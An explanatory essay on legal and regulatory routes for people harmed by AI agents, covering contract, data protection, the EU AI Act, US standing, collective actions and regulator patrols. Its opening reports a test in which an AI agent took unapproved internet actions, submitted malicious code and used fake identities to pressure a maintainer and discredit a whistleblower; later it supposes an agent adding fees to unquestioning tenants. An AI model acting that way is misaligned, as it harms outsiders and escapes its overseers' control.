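The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that nobody had approved. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unapproved actions. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then used invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts.

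Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, and the agent used another false account to try to discredit him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer refused the code. The institute said it was not aware of any real-world harm, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

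The public learned of this incident much faster than in the Medicare case. The technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, dates the agents' activity to 25–28 July. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and disclosed it on 4 August, about a week after the activity.

During the incident, though, the people affected had little chance of working out who was responsible. To complain, they first needed to know who had acted and on whose behalf, and an invented identity misleads them about both. The tenant at least knows who her landlord is, but the maintainer had no obvious way to discover that the accounts belonged to an agent in a British government test.

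Objecting directly to the agent might not have helped. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in replays of the incident, Mythos 5 often went ahead even after researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The original test ran with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and three other models attacked far less often in Anthropic's own replays, so other agents may well respond better. Still, an objection needs to reach a person who can stop the agent, and people can't find that person if the agent hides who runs it.

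### What the law offers

The tenant has better legal protection than the maintainer because she has a lease. In England a notice doesn't by itself end her right to stay. A landlord who wants her out normally needs a court order and has to prove the grounds for it, so she can show a judge her bank statement. This is probably her strongest protection, but if she believes the notice and moves out, she may never see a judge.

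Other people, and the same tenant in other disputes, depend on more general routes:

| Route | Who may use it | Against whom | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A party to the contract, and occasionally an outsider it was meant to benefit | The other party | Compensation, or an order to keep to the contract |
| Data protection law | The person an automated decision concerns | The organisation that made the decision | Information, review by a human, sometimes compensation |
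| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act | The company concerned, through a public authority | Possibly an investigation |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person seriously affected by a decision that relied on certain high-risk systems | The deployer | An explanation |
| Negligence | Someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care, and who suffered a loss the law recognises | The deployer, supplier or developer | Compensation |
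| Agency law | Someone who already has a claim about the agent's conduct | The organisation the agent acted for | A defendant who has to answer the claim |

**Contract.** The tenant can rely on her lease against the landlord, but she isn't a party to the landlord's contract with the agent's supplier. English law lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it or the term is meant to benefit them. Companies often exclude this right in their contracts. A contract claim wouldn't help the maintainer, who had no agreement with the institute about its tests.

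The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* explains that, under British law, organisations must tell people about important automated decisions, and people may contest these decisions and ask for a human to intervene. These rules probably cover an eviction notice but not a £4 charge.

The right depends on how much a human contributed to the decision. If the landlord's staff click "approve" on every notice, the landlord may argue that a person made the decision. The tenant could reply that approving a notice unread isn't meaningful involvement, but she would need the approval record to prove that staff hadn't read it. A landlord normally has a month to answer a request for personal data, so the record might reach her after her four weeks have run out.

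When these rights do apply, they can cover decisions about quite small sums. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court required the ride-hailing company Ola to explain to its drivers the logic of an automated system that imposed penalties and deductions. But people need to know that an organisation is using their information before they can ask about it. The ICO calls use without their knowledge "invisible processing" and warns that it could prevent people from exercising their rights. The rights also cover only information about individuals, so they would have been of little use against an agent that read Medicare's national totals.

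Article 85 of the **EU AI Act** gives the widest right in the table. Any person or company with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it, as the European Commission's *Recital 170* page confirms. The complainant doesn't need to have been harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a ruling on their own case or to compensation. The complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, and a mistaken eviction notice isn't in itself a breach.

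Article 86 is narrower. It covers most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists, and applies when a deployer's decision is based on a system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects. An affected person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights may ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a job applicant rejected on the basis of an AI system's ranking could ask what part the ranking played. Article 86 would require the employer to explain this, but not to reconsider the rejection.

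The tenant probably couldn't use Article 86 even in the EU, because her landlord's agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Article 86 may also be of little use to anyone before December 2027, when the first postponed duties for high-risk systems take effect. Lawmakers added both articles after human rights groups criticised the Commission's original 2021 draft for offering no way to complain.

**Negligence and agency.** A claimant in negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused their loss. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that an agent's unpredictability is not in itself a defence, because courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. They add that deployers should expect agents to exceed their instructions, since so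 many have publicly done so. They are promoting their own registration system, but this argument rests on ordinary case law and seems sound.

The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. English courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on responsibility towards the claimant, and they don't normally compensate ordinary distress. The maintainer and Demir lost time and may have been badly worried, but neither the lost time nor the worry is likely to be enough. If the malicious code had damaged a computer, the computer's owner would have had a better case.

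Agency law mainly helps an affected person identify who is legally responsible for an agent's action. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent, which could make the supplier, as well as the employer, answerable to applicants. Neither case is a full precedent for someone who has no relationship with the organisation that gave the agent its permissions, because Moffatt was the airline's customer and the *Mobley* ruling only let the claim continue.

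### Concrete injury in American federal courts

In the United States, a person who sues in federal court must also show standing, the right to bring the challenge. They need an injury that is concrete, personal to them, and actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a court must be able to remedy it. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), environmental groups challenged a rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from a check for harm to endangered species. Two members said they intended to return some day to see the animals. The Supreme Court held that this intention, without definite plans, was not enough.

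*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied this test to an automated system's mistakes. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had compared customers' names with a government list that included suspected terrorists, and it flagged people who merely shared a name with someone on the list. Of the 8,185 people in the claim, TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853, and the Court let those people seek damages. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to anyone during the period in question. The Court held, by five votes to four, that they had suffered no concrete injury.

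If staff had stopped the agent's draft notice to the tenant whose neighbour shares her surname, she would be in a similar position to the 6,332 and could probably not claim damages in a federal court. Once she has received the notice and paid for a removal van, her injury is concrete. A tenant who has paid £4 too much would also pass this part of the test, because even a small loss of money counts, but the cost of suing would stop that tenant from bringing a claim.

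The rule would be hardest on people who discover a risk before it harms them. A tenant who learned that an agent had unsupervised access to the notices system couldn't claim damages for the risk alone. She might ask for an order to restrict the agent, but she would have to show that a wrongful notice to her was imminent. That would be difficult when about one tenant among thousands receives a wrongful notice each month.

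These limits don't apply everywhere. State courts, which handle most American evictions, follow their own rules, and a tenant whose landlord takes her to court can defend herself without needing a separate right to do so. Public authorities can also act without a private claimant. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

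### How wide the right to challenge should be

Supporters of a broad right to challenge want anyone affected by an agent's action to be able to get a hearing without first proving a breach of contract or a large loss. They argue that deployers otherwise judge their own conduct. The landlord holds the record, decides whether the agent made a mistake, and keeps the money if the complaint is rejected. OpenAI similarly decided for itself when to tell Australia about the breach. Complaints can also help an honest deployer, since one tenant's bank statement could reveal a fault that affects everybody who shares a surname with a neighbour.

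Some critics object to such challenges on principle. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Lujan* that letting Congress authorize anyone to sue over officials' failure to follow the law would transfer the president's job of enforcing the law to the courts. A similar worry applies to private deployers, since whoever complains most would set the priorities instead of a regulator who answers to the public. This is a good argument against letting everyone sue about everything, but a weaker one against a right to have the deployer reconsider a decision about oneself.

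The practical objections are about cost, abuse and privacy. If a half-hour review costs £10, reviewing complaints about all 20,000 of the landlord's monthly adjustments would cost £200,000, a hundred times what tenants lose to the £4 error. AI has made that many complaints more plausible, because a tenant's own agent could dispute every line on every bill.

Services Australia's experience supports the critics here. The inbox that received OpenAI's warning was prone to hoaxes, and staff checked it only once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. When anyone can write to a channel, staff may miss important messages among the rest.

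Screening can reduce the burden. The landlord could require each complaint to quote a reference number from a bill or notice and explain what is wrong, and could accept only one open complaint per action. That would keep out most people with no connection to the case. Rejecting complaints because a machine wrote them would be a mistake. AI may help tenants who struggle with official English, and a tenant's agent might be the first to spot the £4 error. Software can also group complaints, so that if 500 tenants dispute the same fee, staff need to investigate it only once.

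But a landlord who screens complaints is again judging their own conduct. They should have to give reasons for each rejection and keep the rejected complaints so an auditor can sample them. An outside body could hear appeals more cheaply than a court. The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed an AI ombudsman for Britain, an independent official who would help people harmed by AI resolve disputes and direct them to the right regulator.

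People also disagree about whether an eviction should pause while somebody reviews the complaint. A pause protects the tenant, but it also gives people who do owe rent a reason to complain. Suppose all 21 tenants who receive a notice in a month complain, and only one notice is wrongful. Eviction would cost that tenant £5,000 on average, while each day's delay to a justified eviction costs the landlord £35 in unpaid rent.

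Suspending all 21 cases for two days costs £1,400 in delay, plus £210 for the reviews. If the reviews catch the wrongful notice half the time, they save £2,500 on average, so the suspension is worth it. A two-week suspension would cost £9,800 in delay, almost twice the most it could save. On these numbers, the landlord should automatically suspend every case for two days, then extend the suspension only for tenants whose evidence raises a real doubt.

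Disclosure also needs limits, because the evidence about one person often includes information about someone else. To prove that the £1,900 debt isn't hers, the tenant needs to know that the balance came from another account, but not whose account it was. An independent reviewer could see both accounts and confirm the mix-up. The same reviewer could examine the agent's instructions if the supplier considers them a trade secret.

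Security can be a reason to limit what the public learns, but it is a weak reason to delay telling the affected party. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's policy puts incidents that affect outsiders on a slower track for publication. Publishing details of a weakness before anyone has fixed it could help attackers. Warning the portal's operators privately would have carried much less of that risk, and they needed the warning to fix the weakness.

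## Acting for people who are harmed but do not complain

A tenant who has been overcharged £4 has much less reason to complain than the tenant whose eviction notice was based on a neighbour's debt. Suppose she needs 45 minutes to find her lease, compare it with the bill and write to the landlord. If her time is worth £20 an hour, she would use £15 of it to recover £4. Almost all of the 500 tenants overcharged each month will sensibly do nothing, and together they will lose £2,000 a month, or £24,000 a year.

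### Why small losses go unreported

A single complaint could end the problem if it led the landlord to the fault. That would save tenants £24,000 a year for £15 of one person's time, but the tenant who complains would save only about £1.20 a year. This assumes that the agent adjusts her account once a month, with a 2.5% chance each time that she loses another £4. She would save just as much if another tenant complained instead.

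The economist Mancur Olson analysed this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a benefit goes to everyone in a group, each member does better by letting others provide it, so a large group may do nothing even though all its members would gain. Small groups manage better because one member's share can be large enough to justify acting alone. Five companies that lost £4,800 each would probably hire a lawyer, but if 6,000 tenants lost £4 each, probably none of them would, even though the total is the same. Olson observed that large groups which do organise often offer members something outsiders can't get. A tenants' association could attract members with free legal advice and spend part of their fees on checking bills.

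Many tenants never consider whether complaining is worth the trouble, because they don't read that line of the bill or don't know that an agent added it. Rules requiring that people be told about automated decisions have been unstable. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a 2024 US federal memorandum told agencies to notify people affected by AI and let them opt out, but its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements. The paper also draws on interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council and a review of 49 policy documents from 19 states. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document gives those people no enforceable rights. Someone who receives no notice therefore cannot insist on one, and probably doesn't know that it is missing.

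People who do notice a loss may not be able to tell what caused it. A job applicant rejected by ten employers can't see whether the same screening software was behind all ten decisions. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this difficulty with the claim against Workday. The alleged discrimination was spread over thousands of applicants and many employers, and Workday argued that it only supplied the software.

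### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in government. The US Congress can't watch everything that federal agencies do, and it seems to make little effort to. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that Congress has not given up control, and distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself looks for trouble, for example by reading an agency's documents, commissioning studies or holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and object to them, and it steps in when someone objects.

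Relying on complaints, or "fire alarms", takes little of Congress's time. When Congress patrols by reviewing decisions itself, it spends most of its time on ones that turn out to be fine. An alarm directs its attention to decisions that have upset someone, and the people who complain do most of the work of finding the problem. The prospect of a complaint may also be enough to make an agency behave without any intervention. A landlord who relies on tenants' complaints saves time in the same way.

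The arrangement works best for people who are organised and informed. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) discusses a model in which an organised group, such as an industry association, already has the expertise to understand an agency's proposals, while an unorganised one, such as consumers, has to spend resources to find out what they mean. McCubbins and Schwartz thought this bias had become less serious because even disadvantaged groups often had spokesmen. Their argument is more plausible for a public decision by a known agency than for a £4 charge that nobody has noticed.

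Bawn also explains why an alarm may not be believable. The people who raise it have a stake in the outcome, so Congress needs a reason to trust them, such as a reputation they would lose by lying or the trouble they took to report. When a complaints procedure takes effort to use, each complaint is therefore better evidence that something is wrong, but people with small losses stay silent. More of them will complain if it takes one click, but staff will then have to sort real errors from misunderstandings.

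### What few complaints say about safety

A deployer that receives few complaints learns very little about small errors. Suppose the landlord thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has the £4 fault and a 50% chance that it has no fault. If one overcharged tenant in 1,000 complains, there would still be no complaints in about 61% of months with the fault, so a month without complaints lowers the probability of a fault only to 38%. A lack of complaints is much better evidence about evictions. If a fault would cause one wrongful notice a month and the tenant would object 90% of the time, a month without complaints lowers the probability of that fault from 50% to 9%.

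Even with a higher complaint rate, the problem can go unnoticed among other queries. If one in 100 overcharged tenants complains, the fault adds five complaints a month. A landlord who normally gets 40 billing queries a month can expect that number to vary by about six, so five more wouldn't stand out unless staff sorted the queries by amount and cause.

The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. If a landlord hides the complaints form, fewer tenants will complain, and a manager or regulator who treats complaints as a measure of safety will think the agent has improved. Once an audit has found a fault and software has listed the 500 affected tenants, the landlord can check how many of them had complained. If only one had, the landlord should give very little weight to a lack of complaints in future.

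### Who can act instead

Several kinds of organisation can act for people who don't complain. They differ in what they have to prove and who pays for the work:

| Route | Who starts the case | What they must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative action in the EU | A body that a member state has approved, such as a consumer association | A breach of a listed EU law that harms or may harm consumers; for compensation, also their loss | The body or an outside funder; the losing side usually pays costs |
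| Equality body | The body itself, or a person it supports | Unlawful discrimination | Taxpayers |
| Ombudsman | Usually one person who has already complained to the firm | That the firm treated this person unfairly or broke its own rules | Firms, through fees |
| Super-complaint in Britain | An approved consumer body, such as Citizens Advice | That a feature of a market appears to be significantly harming consumers | The consumer body for its research, taxpayers for the reply |
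| Action by an American state's attorney general | The attorney general | Often an unfair or deceptive practice, without proof of each person's loss | Taxpayers, who may get some costs back |
| Regulator acting unprompted | The regulator's staff | A breach of a law it enforces | Taxpayers or regulated firms |

A representative action, a claim that a body brings on behalf of a group, solves Olson's problem by combining everyone's losses in one case. There still has to be enough money at stake. If a case costs £200,000, nobody will fund it to recover the £24,000 that a single landlord overcharges in a year. If 50 such landlords used the same faulty AI agent, the yearly loss would be £1.2 million, and a combined case might be worth bringing.

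The EU's Representative Actions Directive doesn't apply in Britain, where only competition cases have a general procedure for claiming on behalf of everyone who doesn't opt out. Richard Lloyd tried to claim damages from Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing it had allegedly tracked. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected the claim, largely because he had not shown what loss or distress each person had suffered. The overcharged tenants might do better, since their bills prove that each lost exactly £4.

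An ombudsman is free for tenants but usually needs a complaint before it can act. One complaint can be enough if the ombudsman then investigates whether other people have the same problem, as England's Housing Ombudsman can do with social landlords. An equality body could help if, for example, the wrong charges fell mainly on disabled tenants, even if the charges were small.

Super-complaints suit harm spread across a whole market. In 2018 Citizens Advice used one to argue that companies in five markets were charging loyal customers about £4 billion a year more than new ones. The CMA has to respond to a super-complaint within 90 days, but the procedure doesn't itself refund anyone. The consumer body also has to find the pattern before it can complain, and it can't see landlords' billing records.

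Public authorities can demand such records. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states' attorneys general sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that the software let competing landlords share private information and keep rents high, which a tenant could hardly have discovered from a rent demand.

The CMA can also act without a complaint, and since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself whether a firm has broken consumer law. It sent 100 advisory letters about pressure selling and drip pricing, in which a seller adds compulsory fees late in a purchase. Many of the businesses have already changed their behaviour, according to the CMA's account in Freshfields' *The CMA’s 2026-2027 Annual Plan*. This is encouraging evidence about practices that an official can see on a website, but much weaker evidence about errors on private bills.

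### Groups that only software can see

The overcharged tenants at least share a landlord, but software can also sort people into groups that nobody outside the company knows about, such as "likely to default" or "susceptible to gambling adverts". Suppose the landlord's AI agent learned to add fees only for tenants it predicted would never question a bill. Those tenants would have no reason to think they belonged to a group, and the group could change every month.

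In a post on the blog Transformative Private Law, the legal scholar Liubomir Nikiforov argues that such inferred groups fall between three EU laws:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives its rights to people whom someone can identify from the data. National law may let an association sue to stop a breach without being asked by anyone affected, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in a case against Meta in 2022. On Nikiforov's reading, the association can claim compensation only for people who have authorised it to.
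- The Representative Actions Directive protects consumers. It doesn't cover workers whom an employer's software scores, students whom a university's software ranks, or benefit claimants whom a government's software flags for fraud.
- The AI Act requires companies to consider risks to "groups of persons", but it creates no collective claim of its own. It relies on the Representative Actions Directive, which again means that only consumers benefit.

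The gap narrows once a company uses a label to decide what a particular person pays. By then the company normally has that person's name and account, so the GDPR applies and a court could order the company to produce a list. Nikiforov accepts that the law can apply at this point, but objects that it treats a wrong done to a group as a collection of individual wrongs, each of which may look too small or uncertain to pursue.

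Courts may also be more flexible than he expects. In a Dutch case against Oracle and Salesforce, a foundation claimed compensation for about ten million internet users over advertising profiles. Dutch law includes everyone in the group unless they opt out. In 2024 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal let the case proceed and accepted "likes" on a web page as evidence that people supported it.

Nikiforov wants other countries to follow this case by including affected people automatically, accepting digital or anonymous expressions of support, and grouping claimants by the seriousness of their loss so that a court doesn't have to assess everyone separately. Automatic inclusion would make the most difference to someone who has lost £4, because that person is very unlikely to sign up.

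These changes would make existing claims easier to bring, but they wouldn't help a rejected job applicant whom the directive doesn't cover. To help such people, Nikiforov proposes letting trade unions, civil rights groups and similar bodies bring representative actions over harm from AI. He would also add a right of representation to the AI Act and have the authorities enforcing it give priority to complaints from these bodies. These proposals seem more important than the first set, but they would still depend on companies recording which people their software put in each group, since a court can't compensate group members if nobody can identify them.

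### The worry about industrial-scale litigation

Making claims easier to bring can also encourage bad ones. In *From Individual Rights to Industrial Litigation*, Leiser argues that AI has changed the economics of data protection claims. Finding a possible breach, drafting the complaint and gathering claimants used to take skilled work, and each extra claimant added to the cost. Software can now do much of this very cheaply. If claims multiply faster than courts and regulators can assess them, the pressure on companies may depend more on the number of claims than on the harm behind them.

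Leiser also worries that disputes may never end. A company could satisfy a regulator or win in court and then face a mass claim over much the same conduct, because EU law has no general rule about which proceeding comes first or how much weight findings from one should carry in the other.

In *Brillen Rottler*, a man signed up for a German optician's newsletter, asked 13 days later for the data the optician held about him, and sought compensation when the optician refused. The Court of Justice held that a company may refuse such a request if it can clearly show that the person made it to create grounds for a claim. Leiser notes that the standard of proof is high, so the ruling shouldn't obstruct people who only want to know what data a company has.

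The paper's publisher is a think tank that belongs to the law firm Hunton and is funded partly by the firm and more than 85 member companies. Some of these funders presumably have reason to prefer fewer mass claims. The argument about costs is still sound, and Leiser calls for better filters and coordination, not an end to collective claims.

The paper is less convincing where it groups "diffuse" harm with "uncertain" harm as a reason for caution. The £4 error is diffuse but not uncertain, because anyone with the leases and bills can calculate what each tenant lost. A filter that requires evidence of loss would let this claim through, but one that requires each person's loss to be large would block the cases for which representative actions exist.

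Nikiforov thinks the danger is overstated in Europe, where only approved bodies can use the directive, compensation is limited to actual loss, and the losing side generally pays the legal costs. He compares outcomes in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which American owners of roughly 500,000 cars won a $14.7 billion settlement within months. More than 8.5 million Europeans were affected, but settlements in Germany and Britain came years later and totalled about €1 billion. The difference is partly due to different laws and environmental rules, but it gives little support to the idea that Europeans already claim too much.

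### Who brings cases over AI harms

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined the responses to 1,060 incidents of AI harm that a public repository had collected before December 2024, mostly from news reports. The most common response, in 51% of incidents, was a public statement from whoever had caused the harm. People affected received compensation in only 65 incidents, or 6%.

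Of the 176 incidents that led to legal action, users of the AI system started it in 84, advocacy groups in 44, affected non-users in 27, and regulators in 23. Affected non-users therefore took legal action about a third as often as users. This fits the idea that people who never chose an AI system find it harder to challenge, but doesn't prove it, because Xiao and colleagues don't report how many incidents harmed each group.

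Regulators rarely sued, but they led 220 of the 357 investigations and imposed or sought most of the penalties. Xiao and colleagues found that cases started by regulators were much more likely to have concrete consequences than private ones. Regulators may choose stronger cases, which could explain part of the difference.

A language model did most of the coding. It agreed with human coders on 87% of actions and 79% of the groups involved, so small differences between groups could be coding errors. The larger limitation is that the incidents come from reporters, who write about deaths, discrimination and famous companies and are unlikely to notice 500 tenants who each lost £4.

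Pi and colleagues examined 43 cases in more depth, following each from the first challenge to the outcome. The cases show who tends to step in, but not how often harm goes unchallenged, because the researchers chose well-documented cases in which someone had made a specific demand. Individuals usually acted when they had suffered a clear loss. Public-interest groups took up harms that were widespread or hard to trace, by coordinating cases, bringing class actions, approaching regulators or running campaigns. Unions and professional groups sometimes objected before anyone had been hurt.

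Four disputes ended within the year they began, including the one over the algorithm that set British students' A-level grades in 2020. In each, the harm was immediate, people could see which institution had caused it, and the institution had an easy alternative. At the other extreme, a dispute over the formula Idaho used to set disabled people's care budgets had gone on for 14 years. The state first claimed the formula was a trade secret. The claimants then argued that they had no fair way to contest the cuts. A court ordered a replacement in 2017, but the state had not fully introduced it when Pi and colleagues wrote.

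It is hard to get anyone to look for the £4 error, but by these criteria it should be easy to resolve once found, because one landlord is clearly responsible and correcting a fee is cheap.

### Regulators that search for harm

Patrols used to be too expensive for regulators to run everywhere, but software could make them much cheaper. The FCA is developing a "market first responder", an AI agent that will supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Agentic AI* (2026). The FCA is also building tools to supervise the anti-money-laundering controls of 60,000 legal and accounting firms from 2028.

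According to the FCA's June 2026 speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the first responder agent draws on a billion rows of data a day. It is meant to catch market abuse, such as insider dealing, more quickly, not to find small losses to consumers. It can work only because firms already have to report their transactions. Regulators don't have similar data on tenants, because landlords don't send them every tenant's bill and lease.

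The CMA's plans are closer to the landlord's case. Greenberg Traurig reports that the CMA intends to develop AI agents that "detect consumer harms at scale", along with an Internet Lab that imitates a customer's path through a website and saves the evidence. The lab could reveal a hidden fee or a false claim that an offer is about to end, but not an error on an existing tenant's account, because a simulated customer has no lease.

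To find that, a regulator would need access to some real records. At £2 a check, running the 119-check audit at 9,000 landlords would cost about £2.1 million. If one landlord in 20 had a fault like the £4 error, the audits would probably uncover faults that cost tenants about £10 million a year. The FCA is already working on ways for firms to send it machine-readable data, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A housing regulator could ask large landlords for random samples of their records in the same way.

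If a regulator trains its automated patrols on past cases, and most of those began with complaints, the software will learn to look for the kinds of harm that people already report. It would then miss the same harms that a complaint system misses, while appearing to search everywhere. Regulators can guard against this by also running random checks that ignore the software's predictions.

Software that searches for wrongdoing can also harm the people it checks. Pi and colleagues describe the Dutch system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits, which treated foreign or dual nationality as a sign of risk. The authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents, many of whom had little chance of defending themselves. A faulty rule in the FCA's agent could affect thousands of small firms before anyone noticed. Those firms would need to know why the agent had flagged them and to have a person review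 the decision.

The FCA says people will continue to make its regulatory decisions, according to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*. That protects firms only if staff have time to examine what the agent sends them. The Mills Review, an official review of AI in retail finance, advised the FCA to set its thresholds carefully so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage competition or reasonable risk-taking.

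A lack of alerts from an agent can mislead a regulator, just as a lack of complaints can mislead a landlord. If the agent flags nothing at a firm for two years, managers may stop sending inspectors there, even though the agent may be unable to detect the problem. Regulators could test the agent by adding invented errors to a copy of a firm's data and counting how many it finds.

### Remedies that need no complaint

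Tenants don't get their money back just because someone finds the fault. If the landlord refunds only tenants who ask, and 5% do, the landlord keeps £22,800 of the year's £24,000. Tenants who wouldn't give up £15 worth of time to report the error won't do it to fill in a claim form either.

Experience with small refunds supports this. Stagecoach South Western Trains agreed to pay up to £25 million to settle a claim that it had overcharged rail passengers, but passengers had to apply and received only about £216,000. In 2017 Ofcom, the communications regulator, estimated that British phone and broadband customers received compensation for about 15% of slow repairs, late installations and missed appointments. Since 2019, companies in its voluntary scheme have had to pay customers automatically.

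The landlord can do the same by crediting £4 to each account and explaining the credit on the next bill. The difficulty is deciding who should receive it. Checking a month's 600 additions of exactly £4 would cost £1,200, while refunding all of them without checking would cost the landlord only £400 more than the tenants are owed. Unless software can identify the wrong additions cheaply, it makes sense to refund everyone and accept that 100 tenants will get £4 they weren't due.

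A landlord should also have to correct every similar record when a single complaint reveals a fault. Otherwise the cheapest response is to refund the person who complained and leave everyone else's bill uncorrected. Pi and colleagues found this tactic in Arkansas, where officials adjusted individual claimants' home care but resisted changing the algorithm that had cut it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already expects firms to look for the root causes of complaints and to consider whether customers who haven't complained should also receive redress.

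The correction also has to cover whatever followed from the overcharge, such as a late fee, a reminder letter or a bad reference sent to the tenant's next landlord. Software can use the charge's identifier to trace these later records, but someone has to contact any outside company that received the wrong information.

The landlord can try to reach former tenants through the bank account they paid rent from or the forwarding address they left, but some won't be found. If 5% of the year's refunds have no traceable owner, £1,200 will be left over. Letting the landlord keep it would reward poor records, so a court or regulator could order the landlord to pay it into a common fund, such as one that pays for independent advice to tenants.

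Such payments can become an excuse for not compensating people. In *Frank v. Gaos*, which reached the US Supreme Court in 2019, Google agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle privacy claims on behalf of about 129 million people. After legal costs, the money would have gone to organisations working on internet privacy, and almost none of the 129 million would have received anything. Critics objected that some of those organisations already had links to Google or to the claimants' lawyers. Google's excuse was that each person's share would have been a few cents. The landlord has less excuse, because it has most tenants' names, accounts and exact losses. The fund should therefore receive only what is left after a serious attempt to pay the tenants, and the landlord should have no say in who runs it.
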